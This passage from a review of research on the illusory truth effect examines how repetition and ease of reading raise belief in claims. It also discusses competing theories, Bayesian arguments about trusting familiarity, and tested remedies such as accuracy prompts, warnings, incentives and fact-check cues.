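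The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Repetition probably makes absurd claims seem a little truer, at least to some people, but nowhere near believable. Whether repetition affects all claims equally depends on the choice of scale, and Aktepe and Heck point out that no experiment can test that choice. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, a registered replication, raises the same issue about an earlier finding that repetition had a smaller effect on conspiracy claims than on trivia. Participants already found the conspiracy claims less plausible, which alone could explain the difference.

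The constant push also offers another explanation for Shechter and Klauer's first experiment. If repetition shifts every statement equally on the underlying scale, its effect on the number of "true" answers will be smallest for implausible falsehoods, which is what they found. In their trees, a person either retrieves knowledge or doesn't, so the trees can't represent degrees of plausibility. The fluency-first tree's failure is good evidence against that tree, but it doesn't show that people consult knowledge first, because they may weigh knowledge and fluency together, as the additive model assumes.

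### Climate claims

People can also reject a claim because it goes against their side in a public argument, rather than because they know it is false. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) tested whether such opposition protects people from the effect of repetition. American participants who accepted climate science saw some claims typical of climate scientists and some typical of sceptics, for eight seconds each. After 15 minutes of other tasks, they rated these claims and some new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

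| | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' claims, experiment 1 (47 people) | 3.57 | 4.32 |
| Sceptics' claims, experiment 1 | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| Scientists' claims, experiment 2 (110 people) | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| Sceptics' claims, experiment 2 | 3.18 | 3.78 |

Repetition raised ratings of both kinds of claim, somewhat more for the scientists' claims, though that difference could be due to chance. In the second experiment, participants rated a sceptical claim they had seen before about as highly as a scientists' claim that was new to them (3.78 against 3.70). Even among the 36 people in the "Alarmed" group, who were the most worried about climate change, repetition raised ratings of the sceptics' claims from 2.97 to 3.50, but with so few people the true effect could be close to zero.

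The effect held even for claims that participants could identify as sceptical. In the second experiment, Jiang and colleagues asked participants to classify the claims at the end, and repetition had raised ratings of those they labelled as sceptical from 2.46 to 3.14.

These results show that disagreement offers little protection against repetition, but they don't show much about whether knowledge does, because half of the sceptics' claims and half of the scientists' claims in the first experiment were false. Participants also rated new sceptical claims not far below the midpoint of 3.5, so they doubted these claims without being sure they were wrong. People can hold a firm view on whether humans are warming the planet without knowing whether a particular statement about ice or sunspots is correct. The samples were small after Jiang and colleagues excluded nearly half of the first and 39%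 of the second for looking up answers or failing a check for automated responses.

### Readers who know the subject

If an expert retrieves the relevant fact 95% of the time and the other values stay as in the example, the knowledge-first tree predicts that she will accept a repeated falsehood about 3% of the time, while the fluency-first tree predicts 32%. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the studies of absurd statements, in which people kept rejecting statements they had read several times. Repeating a false claim is unlikely to persuade a careful reader who is certain that it is false.

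Repetition is more likely to mislead experts about claims in their subject that they have never checked than about claims they know to be false. A historian may know the causes of a war well but have only a vague idea of how many people died in it, so a repeated death toll can persuade her much as it would anyone else. Her expertise may even hide the problem if she mistakes a familiar figure for one she learned. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024) reports four experiments with 773 participants, in which repeating trivia statements made people more likely to think they had known them before taking part. Feeling that you already knew a claim is therefore poor evidence that it is true.

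Recalling a specific fact that bears on the claim is a better check. In Shechter and Klauer's second experiment, giving people one relevant sentence made them much better at telling true statements from false ones, although it didn't remove the effect of repetition. Outside the experiment, a reader has to think of such a fact herself. If she can't name anything she knows that would make the claim true or false, she should treat it as unchecked, even in her own field.

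## Statements that are easy to read, and when ease is a fair sign of truth

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether ease of reading makes a claim seem truer without any repetition. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. The effect was small (about d = 0.13), roughly a quarter of what Dechêne and colleagues estimated for repeated statements compared with new ones.

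Rhyme may work in a similar way. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a finding by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) that people were more likely to accept an aphorism that rhymed ("Birds of a feather flock together") than a version with the same meaning that didn't ("Birds of a feather flock conjointly"). This effect is harder to attribute to ease of reading than the effect of a change of colour, because replacing a word to remove a rhyme can also change the tone of the sentence.

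The evidence on photographs is mixed. Newman and colleagues reported in 2012 that claims seemed truer next to a photograph that illustrated them without giving evidence, as a picture of a giraffe would for a claim about how long giraffes sleep. Such a picture may make the claim easier to imagine. But in an experiment reported in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020), uninformative pictures made no difference to truth judgements. Participants relied only on whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Perhaps, the paper suggests, people use a feeling of ease alongside what they know about the source only when the feeling is fairly strong. In the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled, people disbelieved headlines with pictures more than plain-text headlines.

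The colour effect has since failed to replicate. In *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2024) report two online studies that repeated a 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke. The original experiment had found that a clearly printed statement seemed especially true when it followed a run of fainter ones. In the new studies, neither the contrast nor the sudden switch affected truth judgements, even though the high-contrast statements were easier to read and participants read them faster. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

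The evidence that ease alone makes claims more believable is much thinner than the evidence that repetition does. This is a problem for the usual explanation, that repetition persuades by making statements easier to read, because a second reading also gives people a memory of the statement and perhaps a reason to believe it.

### How ease could lead to belief

According to the fluency account, repetition makes a statement seem truer because reading it once makes it quicker to read the next time, and the reader feels this as ease. She usually can't tell where the ease comes from because, as Jiang and colleagues note, people are more aware of their feelings than of what caused them. When she is asked whether the statement is true, she takes the ease as evidence and leans towards "true".

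There is good evidence that repetition makes statements easier to process. In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) attached electrodes to the faces of 75 students, who judged new and repeated trivia statements ten minutes and one week after the first exposure. After ten minutes, the students judged repeated statements faster, and the muscle that draws the eyebrows into a frown was less active. Both differences faded over the week, as did the effect on truth judgements. The estimates imply that the gain in speed fell to about a third and the difference in frowning disappeared. These results fit the idea that ease causes belief but don't prove it, because people may also relax when they recognise a statement they already take to be true.

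Reber and Unkelbach cite an experiment by Begg and colleagues (1992) as evidence that conscious reasoning ("I have heard this before, so it is probably right") doesn't fully explain why people believe repeated claims. Participants heard some statements in a man's voice and others in a woman's. The researchers told them that one speaker's statements were all true and the other's were all false. Later, participants were still more likely to call the "false" statements true than to call new statements true. They would have rejected the "false" statements if they had remembered who said them, so they seem to have relied on a sense of familiarity without remembering its source.

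People also seem to discount the feeling of ease when they have another explanation for it. In an experiment that Stump and colleagues summarise, some participants received an irrelevant explanation for any changes in how they felt during the sessions, and repetition affected their judgements less.

Ease of reading may affect judgment most when it is unexpected. Reber and Unkelbach describe a memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams (1998), who showed people real words, pronounceable non-words such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS. Real words were the easiest to read, but participants were most likely to think wrongly that they had already seen the pronounceable non-words. People expect a real word to be easy to read, whereas the unexplained ease of HENSION feels like familiarity. Dechêne and colleagues similarly found that repetition made statements seem truer only when repeated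 and new statements appeared in the same list. If ease matters only by comparison, no claim has an advantage over the others in a text that is equally clear throughout, as a language model's prose tends to be, though the text may still benefit from comparison with a clumsier one. However, Aktepe and Heck found no effect of a sudden switch in contrast, which suggests that surprise doesn't always have this effect.

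### Training people to distrust ease

In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth because, in their experience, easy statements are more often true. If so, they should also be able to learn to treat it as a sign of falsehood.

He tested this with a training phase in which participants saw statements whose truth they knew. For one group, the true ones ("A day has 24 h.") were in high contrast and the false ones ("Aluminum is heavier than gold.") in low contrast. For another group, the contrast was reversed. Everyone then judged whether obscure statements were true, such as one about how cactuses reproduce. The first group showed the usual pattern of judging easy-to-read statements true more often, while the second group did so for the statements that were hard to read.

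Participants may have shown this reversal simply because they noticed that faint print meant "true" and applied that rule, without learning anything about ease. Unkelbach's third experiment is better evidence that people learn about ease itself. Participants again learned from colour contrast that easy-to-read statements were false, but they were then tested on repeated and new statements. They trusted the repeated statements less than the new ones, which a rule about colour can't explain. They seem to have learned to distrust the feeling of ease, whatever produced it.

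Later work casts doubt on this transfer. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that people were slower to learn that ease meant falsehood when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour. They also found that a reversal learned with colour did not carry over to repetition. Perhaps people have a lifetime of evidence that familiar claims tend to be true but hardly any that clearly printed ones do, so the link between clear print and truth is easier to overturn. Or the two kinds of ease may be different feelings, in which case we can learn little about repetition from experiments with colour.

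Other studies support the more general point that people do not always take familiarity as a sign of truth. According to Reber and Unkelbach, Skurnik and colleagues (2000) found that people who believed most familiar statements were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also make a statement seem more fake, depending on the context in which people judge it. When the context was left open, repetition made statements seem less false, which suggests that people trust familiar claims unless something prompts them not to.

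### Effects that ease cannot explain

Feelings play a much smaller part in Unkelbach and Rom's (2017) referential theory, which describes memory as a network of concepts joined by links, some of which support each other while others conflict. A statement activates the concepts it mentions, and the better the active concepts and links fit together, the truer a person judges the statement to be. Reading a new statement creates new links. When the reader sees the statement again, more of its parts are connected in memory, so it fits better and seems truer.

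The fluency account and the referential theory make different predictions about a statement that contradicts one the reader has already seen. The contradiction mentions the same things as the earlier statement, so it should be easier to process than an entirely new statement and, on the fluency account, seem truer. On the referential theory, it should seem less true because it conflicts with the links from the first reading. Unkelbach and Rom tested this with 89 people, in an experiment described in *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025). Participants responded faster to contradictions than to new statements but rated them as less true, which a pure fluency account can't explain.

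Mikell and Powell had a reservation about this result because nobody had warned the participants that some of the first statements might be false. The participants may therefore have taken them all as facts. In three preregistered experiments, Mikell and Powell gave clear warnings and used pairs of statements that were further apart in meaning. Participants first read a false "premise", such as the claim that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Later they judged a statement that the premise implied or ruled out. The astronaut claim rules out the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003, but readers notice this only if they work out that Columbia had a crew.

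In all three experiments, seeing a premise made people modestly more likely to accept what it implied and less likely to accept what it ruled out. For the first two experiments, a simple analysis of "true" and "false" answers implies that if half of people would otherwise call a statement true, about 57% would do so after seeing a premise that implied it, and about 43% after seeing one that ruled it out. The third experiment, which had 475 participants in its main analysis, reminded them on every trial that the premises might be false. In the same true/false analysis, the shift was then only about 3 percentage points and its interval included zero, although the interval for the main analysis, which used the full rating scale, just excluded zero.

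The effect in the first experiment could also have arisen because participants had judged whether each premise was true and wanted their later answers to be consistent with those judgments. Mikell and Powell removed this motive in the second experiment by asking only how interesting the premises were, and the effect became larger.

They conclude that people partly believe what they read, even when they know it may be false, and then draw inferences from it. They don't adopt Unkelbach and Rom's network, and they still think fluency plays a crucial role in the ordinary repetition effect. If they are right about inference, most experiments on repetition miss some of the harm that false claims do, because those experiments measure belief only in the repeated claim. For example, reading the false claim about astronauts also made people doubt a true one they had not seen before.

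Researchers have also tried to find out at what point in a judgement repetition has its effect. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, used a diffusion model, which treats a judgement as a running total of evidence. The total moves up and down at random until it reaches an upper limit, when the person answers "true", or a lower one, when she answers "false". The drift rate v is the average speed at which it moves towards "true". If the lower limit is at 0, the upper limit at a and the starting point at z, the standard form of the model gives:

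P("true") = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

When there is no drift, this reduces to z/a, so if a is 2 and a person starts halfway, at 1, she says "true" half the time. Repetition could raise this to 60% by moving her starting point to 1.2, which gives "true" a head start before she has considered the content. It could also do so by raising the drift rate to 0.2, which means that what she considers favours "true". Both changes produce the same share of "true" answers, but researchers can tell them apart by response times. A head start makes "true" answers faster on average than "false" ones, whereas drift from a halfway start leaves them equally fast.

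In Stump and colleagues' first experiment, with 75 participants, repetition gave "true" a head start and affected the drift rate. It also shortened the model's estimate of the time spent reading and pressing a key. In the second experiment, 81 participants read a question and then judged a one-word answer, so the researchers could time the two steps separately. Repetition made the questions quicker to read and still gave "true" a head start, but it no longer affected the drift rate while people judged the answer. The effect on drift returned when the analysis included reading time, perhaps because people start weighing a claim while they are still reading it.

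These results suggest that repetition works in more than one way, but they don't settle the argument between the two theories. A higher drift rate could come from ease in processing the meaning or from the better-connected memories that Unkelbach and Rom describe. The head start is harder to attribute to coherence among the concepts in a statement, because it exists before the person has weighed the answer. Both theories predict that a person will tend to believe a claim more after one exposure. Their predictions differ for claims she has never seen, where the evidence favours some real change of belief in addition to any feeling of ease.

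### The case for trusting familiarity

Relying on fluency can mislead people in experiments and still serve them well elsewhere. Reber and Unkelbach defend it using the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if the mental process behind it produces true beliefs often enough. They argue that relying on fluency meets this standard as long as most of the statements a person has been exposed to are true.

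Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that a reader has met 40% of the true ones before but only 10% of the false ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim she finds familiar is true:

P(true | familiar) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

Now suppose that someone floods her surroundings with false claims until she has met 60% of them:

P(true | familiar) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4

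Familiar claims are now less likely to be true than unfamiliar ones. Before the flood, 40% of unfamiliar claims were true, and now 60% are. If she calls every familiar claim true and every unfamiliar one false, her share of correct answers falls from 65% to 40%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

On the additive model's log-odds scale, familiarity should get a weight of +1.4 before the flood (the natural logarithm of 0.4/0.1) and −0.4 after it. Repeating an obscure trivia statement once raises people's belief in it by about 0.6. If the pre-flood numbers were realistic, people would be giving familiarity too little weight.

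*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) gives some reasons to think that people meet true claims more often than false ones, such as their tendency to surround themselves with others they trust and seek out reliable news. It also notes that advertisers can exploit the habit of believing familiar claims by repeating misleading ones.

A more common argument is that most claims are true. The review *Judging Truth* uses it to explain why people tend to accept what they hear, and *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* proposes that this tendency is an adaptation to environments where information is usually accurate. But the argument justifies only a general readiness to believe (a response bias), not extra trust in familiar claims. Extra trust is justified only if a given true claim is more likely to be repeated than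 a given false one. The two conditions don't always hold together, as the last row of this table shows.

| | Share of all claims that are true | True claims met before | False claims met before | Chance that a familiar claim is true | Chance that an unfamiliar claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 50% | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| After the flood | 50% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
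| Mostly true claims, but false ones spread further | 90% | 20% | 40% | 82% | 92% |

In the last row, most of the claims the reader has encountered are true, so Reber and Unkelbach's condition holds, and she is right to believe most familiar claims. But each familiar claim is still less likely to be true than one she has never encountered, so she would be wrong to trust a claim more because it is familiar.

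Reber and Unkelbach also set a lenient standard. Goldman's theory requires that the share of beliefs that are true exceed some high threshold, while they ask only that people do better than chance. The 65% in the example meets their standard, but few people would rely on a doctor or an accountant who was right that often.

The argument also doesn't cover every kind of ease. Some ease comes from a quality that matters, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. Repeated claims may also be true more often, for the reasons above. But there is no comparable reason to think that rhyming or brightly printed claims are more often true. Reber and Unkelbach observe that people seem unable to tell the different sources of ease apart, so someone who rightly trusts familiar claims may also trust well-presented ones for no good reason.

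### When most of the news is false

If people trust repeated claims because most of what they encounter is true, they should trust repetition less when most of what they read is false. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) tested this prediction in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*. In their model, a source draws from a stock of true and false statements. If the source favours the truth but sometimes makes mistakes, a statement it repeats is more likely to be true than one it has made only once. If the source never erred, repetition would add no evidence, because one hearing would be enough. If the source prefers falsehoods, repetition should count for less, or even against a statement.

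In their preregistered online experiment, 4,947 people saw 16 news headlines three times and said whether they would like, share or comment on them. For some participants, 12 of the 16 headlines were true, and for others only four were. Both groups then rated their belief in 18 headlines on a 100-point scale. Six of these, three true and three false, were repeated from the first part, and the other 12 were new. The new headlines were mostly true for the first group and mostly false for the second, so the share of true headlines each group saw stayed much the same throughout.

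Repetition had a substantially smaller effect in the group that saw mostly false headlines, though the effects were small overall. Orchinik and colleagues report average effects of 0.8 to 3.8 points for different sets of headlines, and the quality of the surrounding news made a difference of 0.75 to 2.3 points.

Most participants in the mostly false condition showed no illusory truth effect, and some seem to have believed headlines less because they had seen them before. The first finding is weaker than it sounds because each person rated only six repeated headlines, which made individual results noisy. Even if repetition had no influence on anyone, only about half of the participants would fail to show the effect. The difference between the two group averages is better evidence. It is also more informative than the result from Ye and colleagues, who found no detectable influence of the share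 of true statements but had to compare experiments that differed in many other ways.

The experiment shows that people can adjust how much they trust repetition within a single session, without being told to, but not that they would do so with claims they can't judge. People are fairly good at telling true headlines from false ones, so participants could probably notice that they were reading many false ones. Unkelbach's participants also already knew whether the statements that taught them to distrust ease were true. Someone who reads a hundred false claims about an obscure subject can't tell that they are false, so she has no reason to trust repetition less.

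*Repetition Does Not Increase Belief in Claims From Distrusted Politicians* provides some evidence from more realistic material. In its experiment, 2,484 American partisans read real claims by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and repeating a claim did not increase belief in it among people who distrusted the politician who made it. These participants already distrusted the politician, so the result doesn't depend on a mix of headlines that the researchers chose. But they knew who was speaking, and people often remember a claim after they have forgotten where it came from. By contrast, the 2025 study of advertising found that the illusory truth effect was robust whether participants' exposure to advertising was low or high, which suggests that people don't always become warier when they should. Orchinik and colleagues caution that repetition in the laboratory may differ from repetition elsewhere,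 and call for field studies.

Repetition could still mislead a reader who had adjusted perfectly to the average quality of the news. Suppose the reader who has met 40% of true claims and 10% of false ones is exposed to a campaign that repeats one in every 20 false claims until she has met all of those. She has now met 14.5% of the false claims, and a familiar claim is still true 73% of the time. She would be right to keep trusting familiar claims in general, but that trust would also make her more likely to believe the campaign's falsehoods. The experiment by Orchinik and colleagues fits this, since repetition increased belief more when most of the surrounding headlines were true. A campaign is therefore more likely to get a false claim believed by repeating it among accurate news than among other falsehoods.

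## Attempts to reduce the repetition effect by careful thinking

A reader who has adjusted to the average quality of the news can still fall for a few falsehoods planted among accurate reports. She might do better to think about each claim separately. Experiments suggest that this works best when she first reads the claim, and helps much less later, when the claim is already familiar and she is deciding whether to believe it.

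### Judging truth at the first reading

In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the effect of repetition was 0.10 (interval −0.03 to 0.23) when participants rated the truth of each statement during the exposure phase. It was 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were, and 0.47 when they simply read them. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) reports a similar benefit for news headlines in two experiments with 575 people.

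One explanation is that rating a statement's truth makes people search their memory for relevant facts. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh tested this in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, using falsehoods such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". In their third experiment, 68 students rated 100 statements for either interest or truth, then rated the truth of those statements and 100 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. A final quiz showed which of the facts each student knew.

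| Falsehoods | First task | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student knew the fact | Rating interest | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Student knew the fact | Rating truth | 2.44 | 2.32 |
| Student did not know the fact | Rating interest | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| Student did not know the fact | Rating truth | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Rating truth first removed the effect of repetition for falsehoods that students had the knowledge to reject, but made no difference for other falsehoods. Students who rated truth first also gave somewhat lower ratings to new falsehoods that they had the knowledge to reject, so they may have kept checking statements during the second task. General suspicion is an unlikely explanation, because their ratings of falsehoods they lacked the knowledge to reject hardly changed.

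But knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because rating claims for truth when first reading them also reduces the repetition effect for claims that nobody could know. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports two experiments with claims about invented brands. Repetition made the claims seem truer to 527 people who had only read them the first time. Another 519 people had rated the claims' truth the first time, and they later found repeated and new claims about equally true. These were separate experiments, so people were not randomly assigned to read or rate, but both samples came from the same online panel.

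The researchers suggest that people who judge a claim store a "true" or "false" tag with it in memory and sometimes retrieve the tag later. If so, the repetition effect can vanish just because people repeat their first answer, which is no more accurate the second time. The evidence for a truth advantage therefore comes from the falsehoods that students could recognise, and depends on what they already knew.

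How long the protection lasts is less clear. Brashier and colleagues found that it lasted at least two days for known falsehoods, while Ye and colleagues conclude from other studies that it disappears after about two days. In a 2014 experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, the repetition effect returned after a week. These findings would be compatible if people soon forget how they rated an obscure claim but still remember facts they already knew, such as that cheetahs are faster than leopards. However, Brashier and colleagues tested no delay longer than two days. Forgetting could also explain why repetition worked in the 1977 experiment even though participants rated truth in every session, since the sessions were two weeks apart.

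Reading a claim as a question also weakens the effect, even when people don't have to answer it. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, showed 325 people obscure claims, such as one about where the largest lithium deposits are, as either statements or questions. Repetition had an effect of d = 1.04 on the statements and 0.31 on the questions. Questions in the exposure phase reduced the effect about as much when participants later judged the claims as plain statements, so the reduction seems to come from how people first read the claim.

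Few participants could have known the answers, so Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that questions work by raising doubt or bringing alternatives to mind (perhaps the lithium is in Australia). The benefit was smaller in another experiment that mixed statements and questions, as a news feed does, with effects of 0.31 and 0.16. Doubt about obscure claims probably also lowers belief in the true ones. Turning every headline into a question might therefore make readers less credulous without making them better at telling true from false.

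### Warnings

Warning people that some claims are false might achieve the same thing with less work. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, had 220 students read trivia statements and judge three to six days later whether they were true. Before the reading, they told about half of the students that half of the statements were false. Across this experiment and two others, the repetition effect was more than twice as large without such a warning. A warning given only before the judgement had no detectable influence, perhaps because being asked whether a statement is true already suggests that it might not be.

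Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable benefit from warnings at either point. The repetition effect was 0.34 with a warning before the exposure phase and 0.44 without one, but they could not distinguish this difference from chance after adjusting for other features of the experiments. They suggest this may be because many participants also had to rate truth at the first reading, and so would have learned little more from a warning.

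The experiments by Jalbert and colleagues are better evidence on this point, because they assigned people to the warning at random and kept everything else the same. Only 41 of the 366 results in the meta-analysis came from experiments known to have given no warning at exposure, and for another 162 it was unknown whether there was a warning. A warning before reading probably helps people who would otherwise read passively. If so, the meta-analysis may understate the effect of repetition in everyday life, where false claims rarely come with a warning.

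More detailed advice may help even when people receive it as they judge a claim. Jalbert and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg in which explaining the repetition effect and how to resist it reduced the effect, while general warnings did not. The effect remained significant, however, and Mattavelli and colleagues describe the evidence for the reduction as modest.

### Payment, time and thinking style

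If people rely on repetition because they don't make the effort to think, paying them for correct answers should reduce the effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, tested this with 321 people on a university campus. In the best-paid group, participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12 for 120 answers. A second group could gain or lose half as much per answer, and a third received no bonus.

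The best-paid participants took longer over each answer than the unpaid ones (4.2 seconds against 3.8), which suggests they were trying harder. But they were no more accurate, and payment did not reliably reduce the effect of repetition. Across all groups, participants judged 63% of repeated statements true, compared with 51% of new ones. In an unplanned comparison, the effect was slightly smaller among paid participants than unpaid ones (p = 0.048), but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed two people who had answered "false" every time.

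However, participants had little financial reason to stop relying on repetition. Half of the repeated statements were true, so answering "true" to them won about as much money as it lost. This habit could leave participants worse off only when it overrode something they knew, and they knew very little. The best-paid group got 52% of the answers right, which is worth about 50 cents. The experiment shows that trying harder doesn't remove the effect, but people might behave differently if trusting familiar claims lost them money.

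According to Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021), a smaller bonus of $1 also made no difference, even when researchers repeatedly reminded participants of it, and analytic thinkers responded to it no better than other people.

More time doesn't seem to reduce the effect either. Ye and colleagues found a repetition effect of 0.42 when participants had five seconds or less to judge each statement and 0.37 when they could take as long as they liked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the experiment by Bago and colleagues, people judged headlines better after a second look without time pressure, but that experiment measured discernment, not the repetition effect. Extra time may improve discernment by letting people recall more of what they know, which would increase the evidence term in the additive model without changing the cue from repetition.

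People who habitually think more carefully seem just as susceptible to the repetition effect. De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, in *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*, combined seven studies with 2,196 participants. They measured intelligence, dislike of uncertainty, and reliance on intuition or analysis. One measure was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have tempting wrong answers. Across the combined studies, none of these traits had a reliable relationship with the size of the effect. The data were about 21 times more likely if intelligence made no difference than if it did. The same ratio for the reflection test was about 8.

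These ratios may overstate the evidence that thinking style doesn't matter. In four of the studies, each person judged only ten repeated and ten new statements, so individual scores were noisy, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. People who described themselves as analytic showed a larger repetition effect in one of the two studies with the most statements and a smaller effect in the other. Intelligence could also have opposing influences, because a good memory might make a repeated statement feel more familiar, while a habit of questioning first impressions might reduce the weight a person gives to that feeling.

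### A distracting task

If inattention caused the repetition effect, distracting people should make it larger. Ly, Bernstein and Newman registered this prediction in advance for *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* (2024). Participants read trivia statements, and some also had to say whether an underlined word in each statement had fewer than three vowels. They did this in the exposure phase, the test phase or both, while a control group had no extra task.

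In the first of three experiments, which did not vary when people did the task, distraction made no detectable difference. In the other two, the effect was largest in the group with no task. These are the differences between the average ratings of repeated and new statements on a six-point scale:

| When participants counted vowels | Experiment 2 (181 people) | Experiment 3 (162 people) |
|---|---|---|
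| Never | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| Exposure phase only | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Test phase only | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Both phases | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Ly and colleagues think that counting vowels draws attention away from a statement's meaning. Under Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, this would leave weaker links in memory and so reduce the repetition effect. The explanation fits another result from the meta-analysis, that the repetition effect was larger when statements appeared for more than five seconds in the exposure phase, though that pattern weakened under different assumptions about missing data.

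People who counted vowels more accurately also tended to show a larger repetition effect (an average correlation of 0.25 over four experiments). This may be because some people can count vowels and still take in the meaning of a statement. Alternatively, careless participants may have answered everything more randomly, including the truth ratings, which would shrink any difference between repeated and new statements.

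These results suggest that inattention alone does not explain the repetition effect. Someone who reads a false claim carefully in order to understand it may later find it more believable than someone who skims it. Asking whether the claim is true seems to protect the reader. Distraction is not a remedy, since it would presumably also make it harder to learn from accurate claims or recall facts that count against false ones.

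### Information about which claims are true

People can judge claims much better when they are told which ones are false, information that Ye and colleagues call a veracity cue. Repetition increased belief in statements without a cue (an effect of 0.43) and in those people were told were true (0.70). When people were told that statements were false, they believed repeated ones less than new ones (−0.18). Unlike a general warning, these cues separate true claims from false ones, so they can improve discernment.

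The different kinds of cue did not work equally well:

| Cue that a statement is false | Number of results | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A label | 5 | 0.04 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | 7 | −0.57 |
| An unreliable source | 16 | −0.73 |
| Feedback straight after the statement | 2 | −0.91 |
| Feedback later on | 7 | −1.12 |

Ye and colleagues present these estimates as effect sizes, but they look more like changes from the effect without any cue. Their average, weighted by the number of results, is −0.68. That is close to the difference of −0.66 that the main analysis found between false cues and no cues, and far from the overall effect of −0.18. On this reading, labels left the repetition effect unchanged, while feedback and unreliable sources reversed it. If the estimates are instead the remaining effects, labels removed the repetition effect, and feedback and unreliable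 sources still reversed it. Only five results concern labels, which is too few to conclude much about them.

The wording of a label may matter. Ye and colleagues describe earlier work in which labelling claims "disputed by a third-party fact-checker" did little to reduce the repetition effect, but labelling them "false" eliminated it. Labels that only hint that a claim is unreliable do even less. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, a prominent "Advertising" label made no significant difference to later belief among people who had only read the claims, and a small difference among those who had rated their truth.

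A person also has to remember a cue when they need it. Participants in the experiment by Begg and colleagues seem to have forgotten which statements came from the unreliable speaker. The source of the cue has to be accurate too, because labeling a true claim "false" would probably lower belief in it just as it does for a false claim.

### The problem of showing a claim again

Asking people to reconsider a claim usually means showing it to them again, which repeats it. Corrections generally repeat the false claim too, in order to deny it. If belief in the claim then rises, the cause may be people's thinking or the claim's added familiarity. If belief stays the same, thinking may have lowered it while familiarity raised it by the same amount.

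In the experiment by Bago and colleagues, belief in the true headlines hardly changed at the second look. Perhaps reflection had no effect on it, or perhaps reflection made people more sceptical of all the headlines and repetition offset this by making them all seem more plausible. The gap in belief between true and false headlines still widened, which repetition can't explain if it raises belief in both equally. Participants had also judged the headlines' accuracy at the first look, which should have weakened the effect of repetition.

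Repetition could distort a truth advantage if it affected true and false claims differently. Ye and colleagues found a slightly larger effect for true statements than for false ones. If that difference is real, showing claims a second time would produce a truth advantage of 0.13 even without any thinking.

An experiment could separate thinking from repetition by treating some claims in each of three ways:

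1. Participants sort a mixture of true and false claims by topic.
2. The next day, they see a third of the claims again and write down any fact they know that bears on whether each is true. They see another third again and spend the same time on another sorting task. They do not see the remaining third.
3. A week later, they rate their belief in all the claims.

Each claim would appear in every condition for different participants. The effect of thinking is then the difference between reconsidered and re-read claims, and its truth advantage is:

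(true, reconsidered − true, re-read) − (false, reconsidered − false, re-read)

Suppose the experiment gave these average beliefs out of 100:

| | Not shown again | Re-read | Reconsidered |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 60 | 66 | 67 |
| False claims | 45 | 51 | 47 |

Re-reading raises belief in true and false claims alike by 6 points. Compared with re-reading, thinking about a claim raises belief by 1 point if it is true and lowers it by 4 if it is false, which widens the gap between true and false claims by 5 points. But people still believe the falsehoods they reconsidered 2 points more than the ones they never saw again. A researcher who left out the re-read claims might conclude that thinking makes people more gullible, while one who left out the claims that weren't repeated would miss the possibility that bringing up a falsehood did more harm than thinking about it did good.

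Mattavelli and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment by Calvillo and Harris (2023) for not separating the effect of repetition from the effect of sentence form. The experiment compared headlines that people had first read as questions with new headlines in the form of statements, so it is unclear which of the two differences caused the result.

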